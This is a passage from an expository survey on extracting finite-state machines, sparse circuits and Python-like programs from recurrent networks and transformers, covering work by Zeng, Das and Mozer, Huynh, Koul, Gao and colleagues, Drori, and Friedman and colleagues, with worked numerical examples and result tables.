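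Small errors can also add up. A network that checks whether the number of 1s is a multiple of three might store the count as an angle and turn it by 120° for each 1. If training leaves the turn at 121°, the angle is 15° off after fifteen 1s, which does no harm. After sixty 1s it is 60° off, halfway to the next state, and the network starts to give wrong answers. A machine extracted from short strings moves exactly one state for each 1, so it stays correct on long strings but no longer describes the network. Extracting from long strings as well makes the clusters overlap, and the machine acquires extra states or wrong transitions.

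Zeng, Goodman and Smyth observed this merging in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993). They trained second-order networks, in which the input symbol selects the weights that update the state, on four of Tomita's languages and a vending machine that accepts any series of coins worth more than 30 cents. The networks had four or five hidden units and were trained on 100 to 300 strings, with maximum lengths of 10 to 20 symbols. They learned every task, and their states formed clear clusters. Clustering and minimisation gave the correct machines. But on sufficiently long strings the clusters merged in 14 of 15 networks, excluding those for the vending machine, which accepts every long string. In a network trained on strings of up to 15 symbols for the language without "000", the clusters merged on strings of up to 50.

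### A hard state with a substitute gradient

Rounding the state only after training can reduce a network's accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues tried it, one network's accuracy on its own training strings fell from 100% to 85%, and its accuracy on longer strings fell further. Training had done nothing to place the clusters of states on opposite sides of the rounding threshold.

They therefore rounded the state during training as well. Each hidden unit feeds back 0.8 if its activation is at least 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. In the one-unit example with w at 3, a fed-back value of 0.8 gives an activation of 0.71, which rounds to 0.8 again. The unit now keeps the bit for any number of steps, although the bit faded with the same weight before rounding was added. For the backward pass, they replaced the slope of the step function with that of the logistic curve, an early form of the straight-through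 estimator. The journal version, *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), suggests the same rule for other networks with threshold units.

On the language without "000", the trained network used six distinct states, which minimisation reduced to the correct four. Zeng and colleagues report similar results for the other tasks. The discrete network took about 30% more passes through the data on average than the continuous one, but it had to classify every training string correctly before training stopped, while the continuous one only had to come within 0.2 of each target.

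A discrete state cannot drift, but the network may still learn the wrong machine if the training strings fit more than one language. It will then apply that machine consistently to strings of any length. The number of hidden units also limits the number of states the network can represent, since four two-state units have only 16 combinations.

### Clustering during training

Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* (1993), objected that a hard state makes the error surface flat in some places and discontinuous in others, so that true gradient descent is impossible. Their method, DOLCE, hardens the state gradually. It assumes that every observed state is one of a few true states plus Gaussian noise from inaccurate weights. This is the mixture model of soft weight-sharing, applied to states instead of weights. At every step DOLCE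 replaces the state h by an average of the cluster centres cᵢ:

new state = Σᵢ cᵢ P(i | h)

where P(i | h) is the probability that h came from cluster i. Take a single unit with an activation of 0.6 and two equally common clusters centred on 0.2 and 0.8. If both have a width of 0.3, the new state is 0.60, so almost nothing changes. If the width is 0.1, the new state is 0.80. DOLCE narrows the clusters as the training error falls, so the state is nearly free at first and practically discrete at the end. Training starts with more clusters than the task should need, and a penalty on the entropy of their shares (how evenly the states spread over the clusters) makes superfluous ones disappear.

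Das and Mozer tested all seven Tomita languages, with 50 to 150 training strings of at most 5 to 10 symbols and 3,000 new strings for testing. They compared DOLCE with an ordinary recurrent network, with clustering after training, and with rigid rounding during training as in the method of Zeng and colleagues. DOLCE made fewer errors than any of them, and the mixture model did better than a simpler clustering method that ignored the training error. The averages cover ten successful runs per language. Das and Mozer restarted or replaced every run that failed to fit its training strings, so the averages don't show how often each method fails to train. They also compared only errors, so it remains open which method produces the smallest machines.

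### Polarised and noisy states

A penalty that polarises activations, such as Ishikawa's, can act on a recurrent network's state at every time step. A polarised state is easier to round, and small errors in it shrink from step to step. In the one-unit example, each step multiplies a small error in the state by w·h(1 − h), where h is the new activation. With w at 6, this factor is 1.5 near an activation of 0.5, so errors there grow by half at each step. Near 0.93 the factor is 0.4, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.04 and then to 0.016.

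Polarising makes the gradient vanish, and in a recurrent network the gradient shrinks over time steps instead of layers. If each step multiplies it by 0.4, only about a ten-thousandth is left after ten symbols, which is a reason to polarise late in training.

Adding noise to the state during training encourages the same stable solutions without a penalty. Suppose the noise added to the unit's activation at every step has a standard deviation of 0.1. With w at 3, the activation is only 0.09 from the midpoint after five steps, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the bit is wrong about a quarter of the time. With w at 6, the activation is 0.43 from the midpoint and the standard deviation of the accumulated noise stays near 0.11, so errors are very rare. Without noise, the network would pass a test on strings of five symbols with either weight. With noise, the smaller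 weight causes errors even on these short strings, and training can then correct it. Too much noise would make the bit unreliable at any weight.

### The distance term in recurrent networks

Huynh (2012) extended the distance term to simple recurrent networks by rewarding distance between the hidden states at different time steps. He kept the average size of the term's gradient at a fixed ratio, between 0.5 and 1, to that of the training error's gradient, because the error starts large and would otherwise outweigh the term early in training.

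His extraction program starts with as many clusters as there are output symbols. It splits a cluster whenever two of its states lead to different clusters after the same input, or to different outputs. A badly organised network therefore produces a machine that is large but still correct, at least on the examples used for extraction.

Huynh used four data sets. The first contains strings of 5 to 50 symbols built from "ba", "dii" and "guuu", and the network has to predict the next symbol. The second is the Tomita language of strings without "000", which average 30 symbols. The other two consist of short artificial English sentences, averaging four and five words. The table gives averages over 100 runs and includes the network's squared test error per time step.

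| Data set | States, ordinary training | States, distance term | Smallest machine | Error, ordinary training | Error, distance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba, dii, guuu | 115.8 | 9.4 | 7 | 0.185 | 0.197 |
| No "000" | 18.5 | 6.6 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Sentences, small grammar | 72.1 | 7.4 | 6 | 0.413 | 0.420 |
| Sentences, larger grammar | 73.5 | 6.2 | 4 | 0.752 | 0.766 |

The reduction is much larger than in most of Huynh's feedforward experiments, and the error hardly changes. Results also varied far less between runs, with the standard deviation of the number of states falling from 92 to 6 on the first data set. The network for that data set had only two hidden units, but in the best runs they represented all seven states because some activations settled between 0 and 1. With strictly binary units, the network would have needed three.

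These machines may still drift on long strings, because the state remained continuous. The distance term makes clusters compact and far apart, which ought to help, but the experiments did not measure this. The test strings came from the same collections as the training strings, so they were no longer than those used in training. For the larger grammar, Huynh extracted the machines from a reduced test set containing a single sentence form. A machine for the full grammar would have been bigger.

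### Discrete bottlenecks in game-playing networks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, started from finished networks that choose actions in a game. They recorded a network's states during play and trained an autoencoder to reproduce them through a narrow layer whose units can only output −1, 0 or 1. They then inserted this bottleneck into the connection that carries the state to the next time step, and a second one behind the layers that process the image. The units of the narrow layer use the activation function

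1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

Its slope at zero is zero, so a range of inputs gives values close to 0 and the middle level is easy to reach. When insertion changed the network's behaviour, Koul and colleagues retrained it to match the original network's probabilities for each action. This was more stable than training it only on the actions the original chose.

On the Tomita languages, with strings of 1 to 50 symbols, most networks needed no retraining. The most informative exception for extraction is the fifth language, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. With 16 units in the bottleneck, the network was perfect and its 316 states minimised to the correct four. With eight units, its accuracy was 96%, and 115 states remained after minimisation. A nearly correct network can thus need a far larger machine than a correct one, because the machine has to reproduce every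 mistake.

The next table gives scores and state counts for six Atari games, with a 64-unit bottleneck for the state and a 100-unit bottleneck for the image.

| Game | Original score | After insertion | After retraining | States | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 | 4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 | 33 |
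| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 |

Retraining recovered all of the lost performance in Pong and Boxing but only part of it in Breakout and Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the remaining gap to rare situations that the bottlenecks reproduced badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the discrete network did not press it and ran out of time. Retraining on recorded play mostly corrects behaviour in situations that are common in the recordings, so rare but decisive situations need extra examples.

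Koul and colleagues could not train a good discrete network for these games from scratch. The only approach that worked here was to train the network with a continuous state, discretise that state, and then retrain.

### When a small machine misleads

Minimising a machine can remove distinctions that a reader needs. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that minimisation often put images that look quite different to a person in the same state. They therefore kept the full machine and simplified only its drawing, for example by collapsing any chain of states without a branch into one arrow. The simplified drawing shows the decision points, which are the states where the next step depends on the input.

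One of Danesh and colleagues' finite-state machines for Breakout had 2,479 states but only four decision points. They deleted all but one branch at each decision point, and the score stayed at 404. This worked for all seven Atari games they studied. The networks were in effect playing a fixed sequence of actions, which is possible because these versions of the games are deterministic.

Koul and colleagues interpreted their minimal machine for Pong as reacting only to the current image, without needing memory. But the full machine can play equally well without using the image. Both interpretations fit the score, because in a deterministic game the time step and the image carry the same information. A machine that reproduces a network's behaviour under one set of conditions therefore doesn't show which information the network uses.

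In a spacecraft-landing task, where the full machine had hundreds of decision points, neither approach was satisfactory. Deleting branches left 1,321 of 1,389 states. Minimisation left 19, but the score fell from 204.9 to 147. The score probably fell because the extracted table has gaps wherever a transition never occurred in the recorded runs, and minimisation may fill those gaps with whatever merges the most states. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well as tasks become more random.

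For some purposes, the extracted machine does not need to be readable by people. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the bottleneck to obtain a finite controller from a recurrent network, so that a program can check the policy against a formal specification.

### From states to programs

A list of states is a clumsy description of a network that stores numbers. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned recurrent networks into short Python programs with variables. Their method, MIPS, has four stages:

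1. Search for the smallest network that solves the task with 100% test accuracy.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that computes the same function, and round weights within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Cluster the hidden states and assign each cluster a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the shortest formulas that reproduce the resulting tables.

Many sets of weights give a recurrent network the same behaviour, and the second stage chooses among them. If the network's state update is linear, this stage can rotate and stretch the space of hidden states without changing any output, and it chooses the version with the fewest interactions between state variables. For a network that adds the last five numbers, this changed a program full of constants such as 483 and −187 into one that shifts five stored numbers along and adds them up.

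For the third stage, suppose one hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and the unit stores the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. A table of clusters would have no entry for 3 because it never occurred, but a formula covers it.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all on lists of 10 or 20 elements. One program adds two binary numbers digit by digit with a carry bit, and Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove it correct for numbers of any length, which is a stronger guarantee than any test on long strings. They included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so the 30 failures come from extraction, not training. In some failures, noise or curvature in the state put a few wrong numbers into the tables, so no short formula fitted. In others, such as finding the most frequent digit so far,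 the network computed with continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to find. A small absolute-value penalty on the weights sometimes helped by aligning the stored numbers with the hidden units.

### Counting, stacks and the number of states

Some languages have no finite-state machine that recognises them. To check whether brackets balance, a program has to track how many are open, and that number has no upper limit. A machine that handles up to ten open brackets needs 11 states, plus one for strings that have already failed, and it gives wrong answers at a depth of 11. With two kinds of bracket, the order matters too, so the program needs a stack (a memory that returns the most recently stored item first). There are 2,047 possible stacks up to depth ten. A network trained on shallow examples may yield a simple machine that is right on all of them but fails on deeper ones.

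Huynh's sentence data do not test this limit, although he calls the grammars context-free, a class that can require a stack. The small grammar produces only 2,112 different sentences, and in the larger one, as he prints it, phrases repeat only at their ends, so a finite-state machine is enough for both.

A single integer variable can replace infinitely many states. MIPS extracted a correct program for the running sum of a list, which needs one such variable and can't be computed with a finite number of states. It failed on balanced brackets, although a counter would have been enough there too.

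Even a finite-state machine can be too large to read. Storing the last ten bits takes 1,024 states, though a program can do it with ten variables that each copy their neighbour. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that a bottleneck of B three-level units allows up to 3ᴮ states, though the number that occur may be far smaller. For the 64 units in the Atari networks, the bound is about 3 × 10³⁰, but only 1,898 states occurred in Breakout. Converting states into variables also quickly becomes harder as the number of bits grows. To interpret clusters as b bits, MIPS tries every assignment of the 2ᵇ clusters to bit patterns, which means 40,320 assignments for three bits and about 21 trillion for four. This may be why it solved the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four.

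## Sparse and discrete transformers

Large language models are transformers, networks that predict how a text continues. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers, the embedding, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. This running total is the residual stream, and each position in the vector is a channel. A feedforward layer works on one token at a time and consists of hidden units like those in the earlier sections. An attention layer moves information between tokens through several heads. A head computes a query for the token that receives information, and a key and a value for each token that can supply it. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a probability for every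 possible next token.

Rule extraction from transformers has more modest goals than a complete rule set. One is to find a circuit, a small set of units and connections that performs one narrow task, such as closing a quotation mark. The other is to write a computer program that reproduces the whole network, but so far this requires a small network trained under strict constraints.

### One weight in a thousand

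In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero. Most of their models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and read up to 256 tokens of Python code at a time. Each training step updates the weights in the ordinary way, then sets all but the largest in each matrix, by absolute value, to zero. Training starts with all the weights and keeps fewer of them over its first half, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models.

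Setiono's pruning removes connections permanently, but a weight zeroed by Gao and colleagues' method can return because the program still computes its gradient. To return, though, the weight must go from zero past the smallest surviving weight in a single update. Gao and colleagues suspect their method explores different sets of connections inefficiently. Many hidden units also end up unused, although the program is meant to leave each one at least four weights.

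The limit on connections addresses Craven's objection that networks spread one concept over many hidden units. A unit that can read only a few channels cannot easily use a concept spread over hundreds of them, so training favours storing each concept in a few places. A milder limit on activations keeps only the largest quarter of the values at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, and sets the rest to zero.

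One part of the network stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens (about 4.2 million), which adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current one. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store which tokens often follow which. The table hardly interferes with extraction, because each entry has a simple meaning on its own.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the number of nonzero weights, using a smooth approximation that works with backpropagation. On a toy language task, the penalty gave a slightly higher error than the fixed limit at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often switched off all the network's weights and stopped it from learning, as overly strong decay does in small networks.

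### Isolating a circuit

Even a sparse model contains far more connections than one task needs. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that performs each one. The nodes of a circuit are hidden units, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

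The search gives every node a mask, a number between −1 and 1 that keeps the node if it is positive and removes it otherwise. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, using a straight-through estimator, to minimise

error on the task + a constant × number of nodes kept

A removed node still outputs its average activation over the training data, which preserves any constant contribution it made, much as adding an always-on unit's contribution to the next layer's bias does. The search's target is an average cross-entropy of 0.15 on the task, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

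The circuits were sufficient, since the network still performed each task when every node outside that task's circuit was fixed at its average. They were also necessary, since fixing only the circuit's nodes in this way ruined performance. They were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted Python code equally well.

### Three circuits read by hand

Gao and colleagues then worked out how three of the circuits function, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three are probably not typical.

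The first circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and has 12 nodes and nine edges. Two hidden units in the first feedforward layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second unit's output as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative value favours a single one. Two if-then rules describe this circuit completely on its task. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit.

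The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one residual channel. A second head makes two closing brackets more likely if that average exceeds a threshold.

If the network works this way, it should make two kinds of error. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the network classifies both correctly. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the network should treat it as flat. An extra open bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite error. Gao and colleagues tested the complete network and found both errors. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that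 they count brackets in a similar way.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that defines its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit only in outline.

Finding such circuits without starting from a task would be much harder. Gao and colleagues think it is possible to find the quotation-mark circuit this way. But the bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and related components that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217.

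### Loss against circuit size

Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Each unit then has fewer connections, and training can choose among more possible ones. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits small beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

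Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On one common processor, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other circuits perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce the difference in efficiency but not eliminate it, and conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

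### Bridges to dense models

One way around this problem is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues train the sparse model alongside the dense model and connect the two with bridges before every attention and feedforward layer. One part of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also runs mixed networks, which start in one model and finish in the other, and rewards predictions close to the dense model's.

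Two experiments used bridges to change a dense model's behaviour. In the first, Gao and colleagues gave the sparse and dense models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to its value for a single mark, then transferred the change to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The second experiment used a channel that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon, and had a weaker effect in the expected direction. These preliminary results show that the dense model uses information corresponding to a readable channel, but not that its circuit has the same form.

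### Whether the circuit is the model's own

A circuit can perform a task in a way the original network does not. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the work with two-layer models trained on simple children's stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, and on the third, two of them did. But four further tests cast doubt on the circuits:

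- **A nonsense task.** The search looked for a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.
- **A missing step.** In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. The circuit had no queries or keys for this head, which therefore attended to all tokens equally. It worked only because the remaining value channels were almost silent on everything except names.
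- **Changed meanings.** One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit. Another detected questions only in the circuit.
- **Different answers on new inputs.** In sentences such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these, a circuit can simply choose the pronoun opposite to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

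The two rules gave the same outputs on all the examples used in the search, as with the "2 of 3" unit in the section on rounding.

Removing nodes can also make a mechanism look effective when other nodes cancelled it in the full network. Suppose three nodes add 3, −3 and 1 to the score of the correct token, for a total of 1. A search that keeps only the first node gets a score of 3 and looks successful, although the second node cancelled the first in the full network. One reply to Drori's post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary removes whichever nodes outside the circuit make the error largest. Removing only the third node would leave a score of zero, because the first two cancel, and would show that the first node alone doesn't explain the full network's score.

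Drori found that the normalisation that rescales activations before the final prediction can also make results misleading. Suppose the full network produces a vector of length 10 with a component of 1 in the direction of the correct token. Scaling the vector to length 1 reduces that component to 0.1. If pruning leaves a vector of length 1 with a component of 0.5, the component is still 0.5 after scaling, so the circuit seems to favour the token more strongly than the full network did. Keeping the original scaling factors made the circuits much larger. It improved their answers on new inputs in one model but made them worse in another.

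Drori's criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail stricter tests, such as replacing a node outside the circuit with any value it normally takes. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

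The best evidence for a circuit is a correct prediction about how the full network behaves on inputs that were not used to find the circuit. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed such a test, but many of Drori's pronoun circuits failed one.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also explain single weights on ordinary text, without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight in a feedforward layer to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python conditions describing those places, for example "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

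They scored a condition by restoring the weight only where the condition was true, and then only where it was false. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only where the condition is true cuts that rise to 0.00004, the recovery is 90%. If restoring it only where the condition is false cuts the rise to 0.00036, the inverse recovery is 10%. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse recovery, which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best condition scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens.

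The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12 to 31%, which matches none of the columns. The last column is the safest to rely on, and in it Drori's two models differ more than sixfold. Changing the language model that writes the conditions shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

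One hidden unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and their conditions separate numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. These conditions are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but they are not a rule for the unit, because they predict when each weight matters, not what the unit computes from all its weights together. They also test only nearby tokens, so they cannot express a condition such as "inside an open string".

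Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse model as a sparse core coupled to a dense output head. Drori mentions no such head, only bridges to a separate dense model during training. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a dense output layer would make readable circuits easier to obtain.

### Sparse but not discrete

The surviving weights in these models are still arbitrary real numbers. Unlike Blasig's and Duch's penalties, the training doesn't pull them towards shared values, so a unit with many inputs would still need rounding or a subset search before anyone could write its rule. The quotation-mark circuit needs neither because it has so few connections that only their signs matter.

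Activations are closer to discrete values, but not uniformly. Gao and colleagues tested this by inserting a step function with two output levels, ℓ and r, at every node of a circuit:

output = ℓ if the activation is below (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

Many circuits still performed their tasks after the step was introduced gradually and the levels were adjusted during training, although the results were noisy. Some nodes need more than two levels. One node in a bracket circuit has three, which represent being outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily with position in the text.

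Among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights were generally easier to convert to two levels, but those with fewer had smaller circuits. González and colleagues had found the same conflict in small networks, where pruning left units that needed several thresholds. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed tended to make conversion easier and circuits smaller.

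### Sparse activations and sparse attention

Sparsity can also apply to activations alone. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps only the outputs of the most active hidden units in each feedforward layer, and most units come to represent a single concept. The main model has an automated interpretability score of 0.866 and contains compact, readable circuits. A moderate increase in width can offset the loss in predictive ability from extreme sparsity.

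However, limiting activations does not limit connections, so a unit that is active on few tokens can still have thousands of small weights, like those that complicated Towell and Shavlik's example. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that sparse weights are the most direct way to rule out interference from such connections, but at a "terrible cost" in training.

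In SoLU, an earlier activation function, strong activations in a hidden layer suppress weak ones. Barez and colleagues explain that the weak activations still carried mixtures of concepts and that a later normalisation step could amplify them again, so the network could still use them despite the suppression. They also describe how Draye and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model until each attention head attended to only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original model's, so this is an option that takes less compute when attention is the hard part to interpret, though the feedforward weights remain dense.

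Some of the structure may exist without special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the hidden units of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, the separate networks that researchers often train to break activations into concepts. This weakens the case for sparse training if the goal is only to list the units involved in a task, but ordinary models still have many small weights between those units.

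### Transformers that print as programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, pursued the second goal. Their transformer consists of discrete choices that a program can print as Python code. The design has three main constraints:

- **Separate variables.** The residual stream is a list of named variables, each with k possible values. Every module reads a fixed few of them and writes its result to a new one, so no two modules mix their outputs.
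- **Hard attention.** Each head chooses one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A table assigns a single matching key value to each query value. The head reads from the nearest token that matches, or from the first token if none does.
- **Lookup tables.** A feedforward module usually reads two variables and writes one. It may use any weights internally, because a table with k² rows describes it completely, as in the truth-table networks of Benamira and colleagues.

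Some heads count matching tokens instead of copying a value, so they output whole numbers.

Friedman and colleagues train these choices with Gumbel noise, as in the logic-gate networks, and lower the temperature until each sample is almost a single option. After training, a program selects the most likely option for each choice and prints the resulting code, which computes exactly the same function as the discrete network.

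Two heads can work together to solve a small recall task. The input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the task is to recall the number that followed this letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The first head copies the previous token to each position, so the position of the 1 now also stores "a". The second head, at the final "a", attends to the position that stores "a" and copies the 1 from there. The model learned this solution during training, and the program made no errors on the test set.

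Friedman and colleagues then trained programs for seven algorithmic tasks, with sequences of at most 16 symbols for the bracket tasks and eight for the others:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count how often each letter occurs | 100.0% |
| Sort | 99.83% |
| Reverse | 99.79% |
| Check brackets, one kind | 99.30% |
| Check brackets, two kinds | 99.09% |
| Count letters that occur equally often | 98.40% |
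| List letters by frequency | 75.69% |

Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks. Accuracy fell for both kinds of network as sequences and vocabularies grew, but much faster for the programs, which were more than 50 percentage points behind in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap more to training than to the constraints, because people can write perfect programs in the same form for many of the tasks. The best learned program for sorting used three layers with eight heads each, whereas a known solution needs two layers with one head each.

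The code is exact, but it doesn't always make clear why the program works. A smaller sorting program, with an accuracy above 99%, has about 300 lines, not counting the weights that turn its variables into an answer. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling most of the later ones, which makes those digits more likely there. The program combines many such hints instead of following a sorting procedure, so a reader can trace every step with an ordinary debugger and still not find a short explanation.

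The method also worked on a modest language task, finding the names of people, organisations and places in news sentences of up to 32 words. The program's F1 score, which reflects both missed names and false alarms, was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. One head copied information about the preceding word, and words such as "at" and "in" made a place name more likely. Each label again depended on a weighted sum of many such features.

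Later work has tried to make this approach more accurate and its programs easier to verify. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) aims to narrow the gap between performance and interpretability. *Weights to Code* (2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which is meant to produce verifiable, human-readable programs.

### A circuit or a program

No study has tested sparse circuits and Transformer Programs on the same tasks, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

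| | Sparse transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|
| Training task | Predicting Python code | One short algorithmic or language task |
| What is extracted | A circuit for one choice between two tokens | Code for the whole network |
| Accuracy | Probability of about 86% for the correct token | Above 99% on five of seven algorithmic tasks |
| Agreement with the network | Approximate, and uncertain on other inputs | Exact |
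| Main obstacle | Cost of training, and unfaithful circuits | Training fails on longer inputs |

The sparse transformer learns by far the harder task, but each circuit explains only a small part of what it learned. The 86% figure is also a target that Gao and colleagues set for the search, and they could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges.

Brackets are the closest the two approaches come to a shared problem. The sparse transformer averages its bracket signal, so the signal fades as a list grows. The counting heads in a Transformer Program add instead, so a count of two stays two however many other tokens follow. But Friedman and colleagues built counting into the network, whereas the sparse transformer learned its method in training. The discrete design is the better choice for a short task with a known set of useful operations, because the extracted code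 needs no test of fidelity. A sparse circuit is the more realistic goal for behaviour that emerges only from training on a large body of text, provided its predictions are then tested on the full network.

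## What extractability costs, and the alternatives

A network trained for extraction can lose accuracy in three ways. Training may fail to find a solution that the discrete form can express, the network may be unable to represent the function at all, or rounding may damage a function that the network had learned correctly. Friedman and colleagues attribute their programs' loss of accuracy mainly to the failure in training.

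Each loss has its own remedy, so it helps to measure them separately. Testing the same network just before and just after rounding isolates the loss from rounding. The rest is the gap between the unrounded network and one trained without constraints. If more hidden units close this gap, the constrained network was probably too small. If more random starts or a slower rise in the penalty close it, training had got stuck. These two tests overlap because larger networks are often also easier to train. A hand-built solution is better evidence because it proves the constrained form is expressive enough.

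### A function that favours smooth units

Maass, Schnitger and Sontag (1991), in *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits*, proved that two-state threshold units can be much less efficient than smooth ones. In their example, the input is two lists of n bits, and the output is 1 if exactly one list contains at least as many 1s as 0s. Four smooth hidden units and one output unit can compute this for any n, but a single hidden layer of threshold units has to grow with n, however large its weights are.

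The smooth network works as follows. Let u be a weighted sum that is positive if at least half of the x bits are 1 and negative otherwise, and let v be the same for y. The two have opposite signs exactly when |u − v| is greater than |u + v|. To compare these sizes, the network needs a function that rises in both directions from zero, and two logistic units can provide one:

θ(z) = σ(z − 1) + σ(−z − 1)

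Here σ is the logistic function. θ(0) is 0.54, and θ(1) and θ(−1) are both 0.62. Two hidden units compute θ(u − v), two more compute θ(u + v), and the output unit is on if θ(u − v) is larger than θ(u + v). With u at 0.5 and v at −0.5, the difference is 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08, so the output is 1. With both at 0.5, the difference is −0.08, so the output is 0. The output depends on small differences between graded activations, which rounding would erase. When the lists are almost evenly split, the difference can shrink to the order of 1/n².

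A second hidden layer removes the difficulty. Two threshold units can detect the two majorities, two more can detect "x but not y" and "y but not x", and the output unit joins the last two with an OR. The network again has five units, and each is an M-of-N rule. For this function, the threshold network is therefore no larger than the smooth one and far easier to read.

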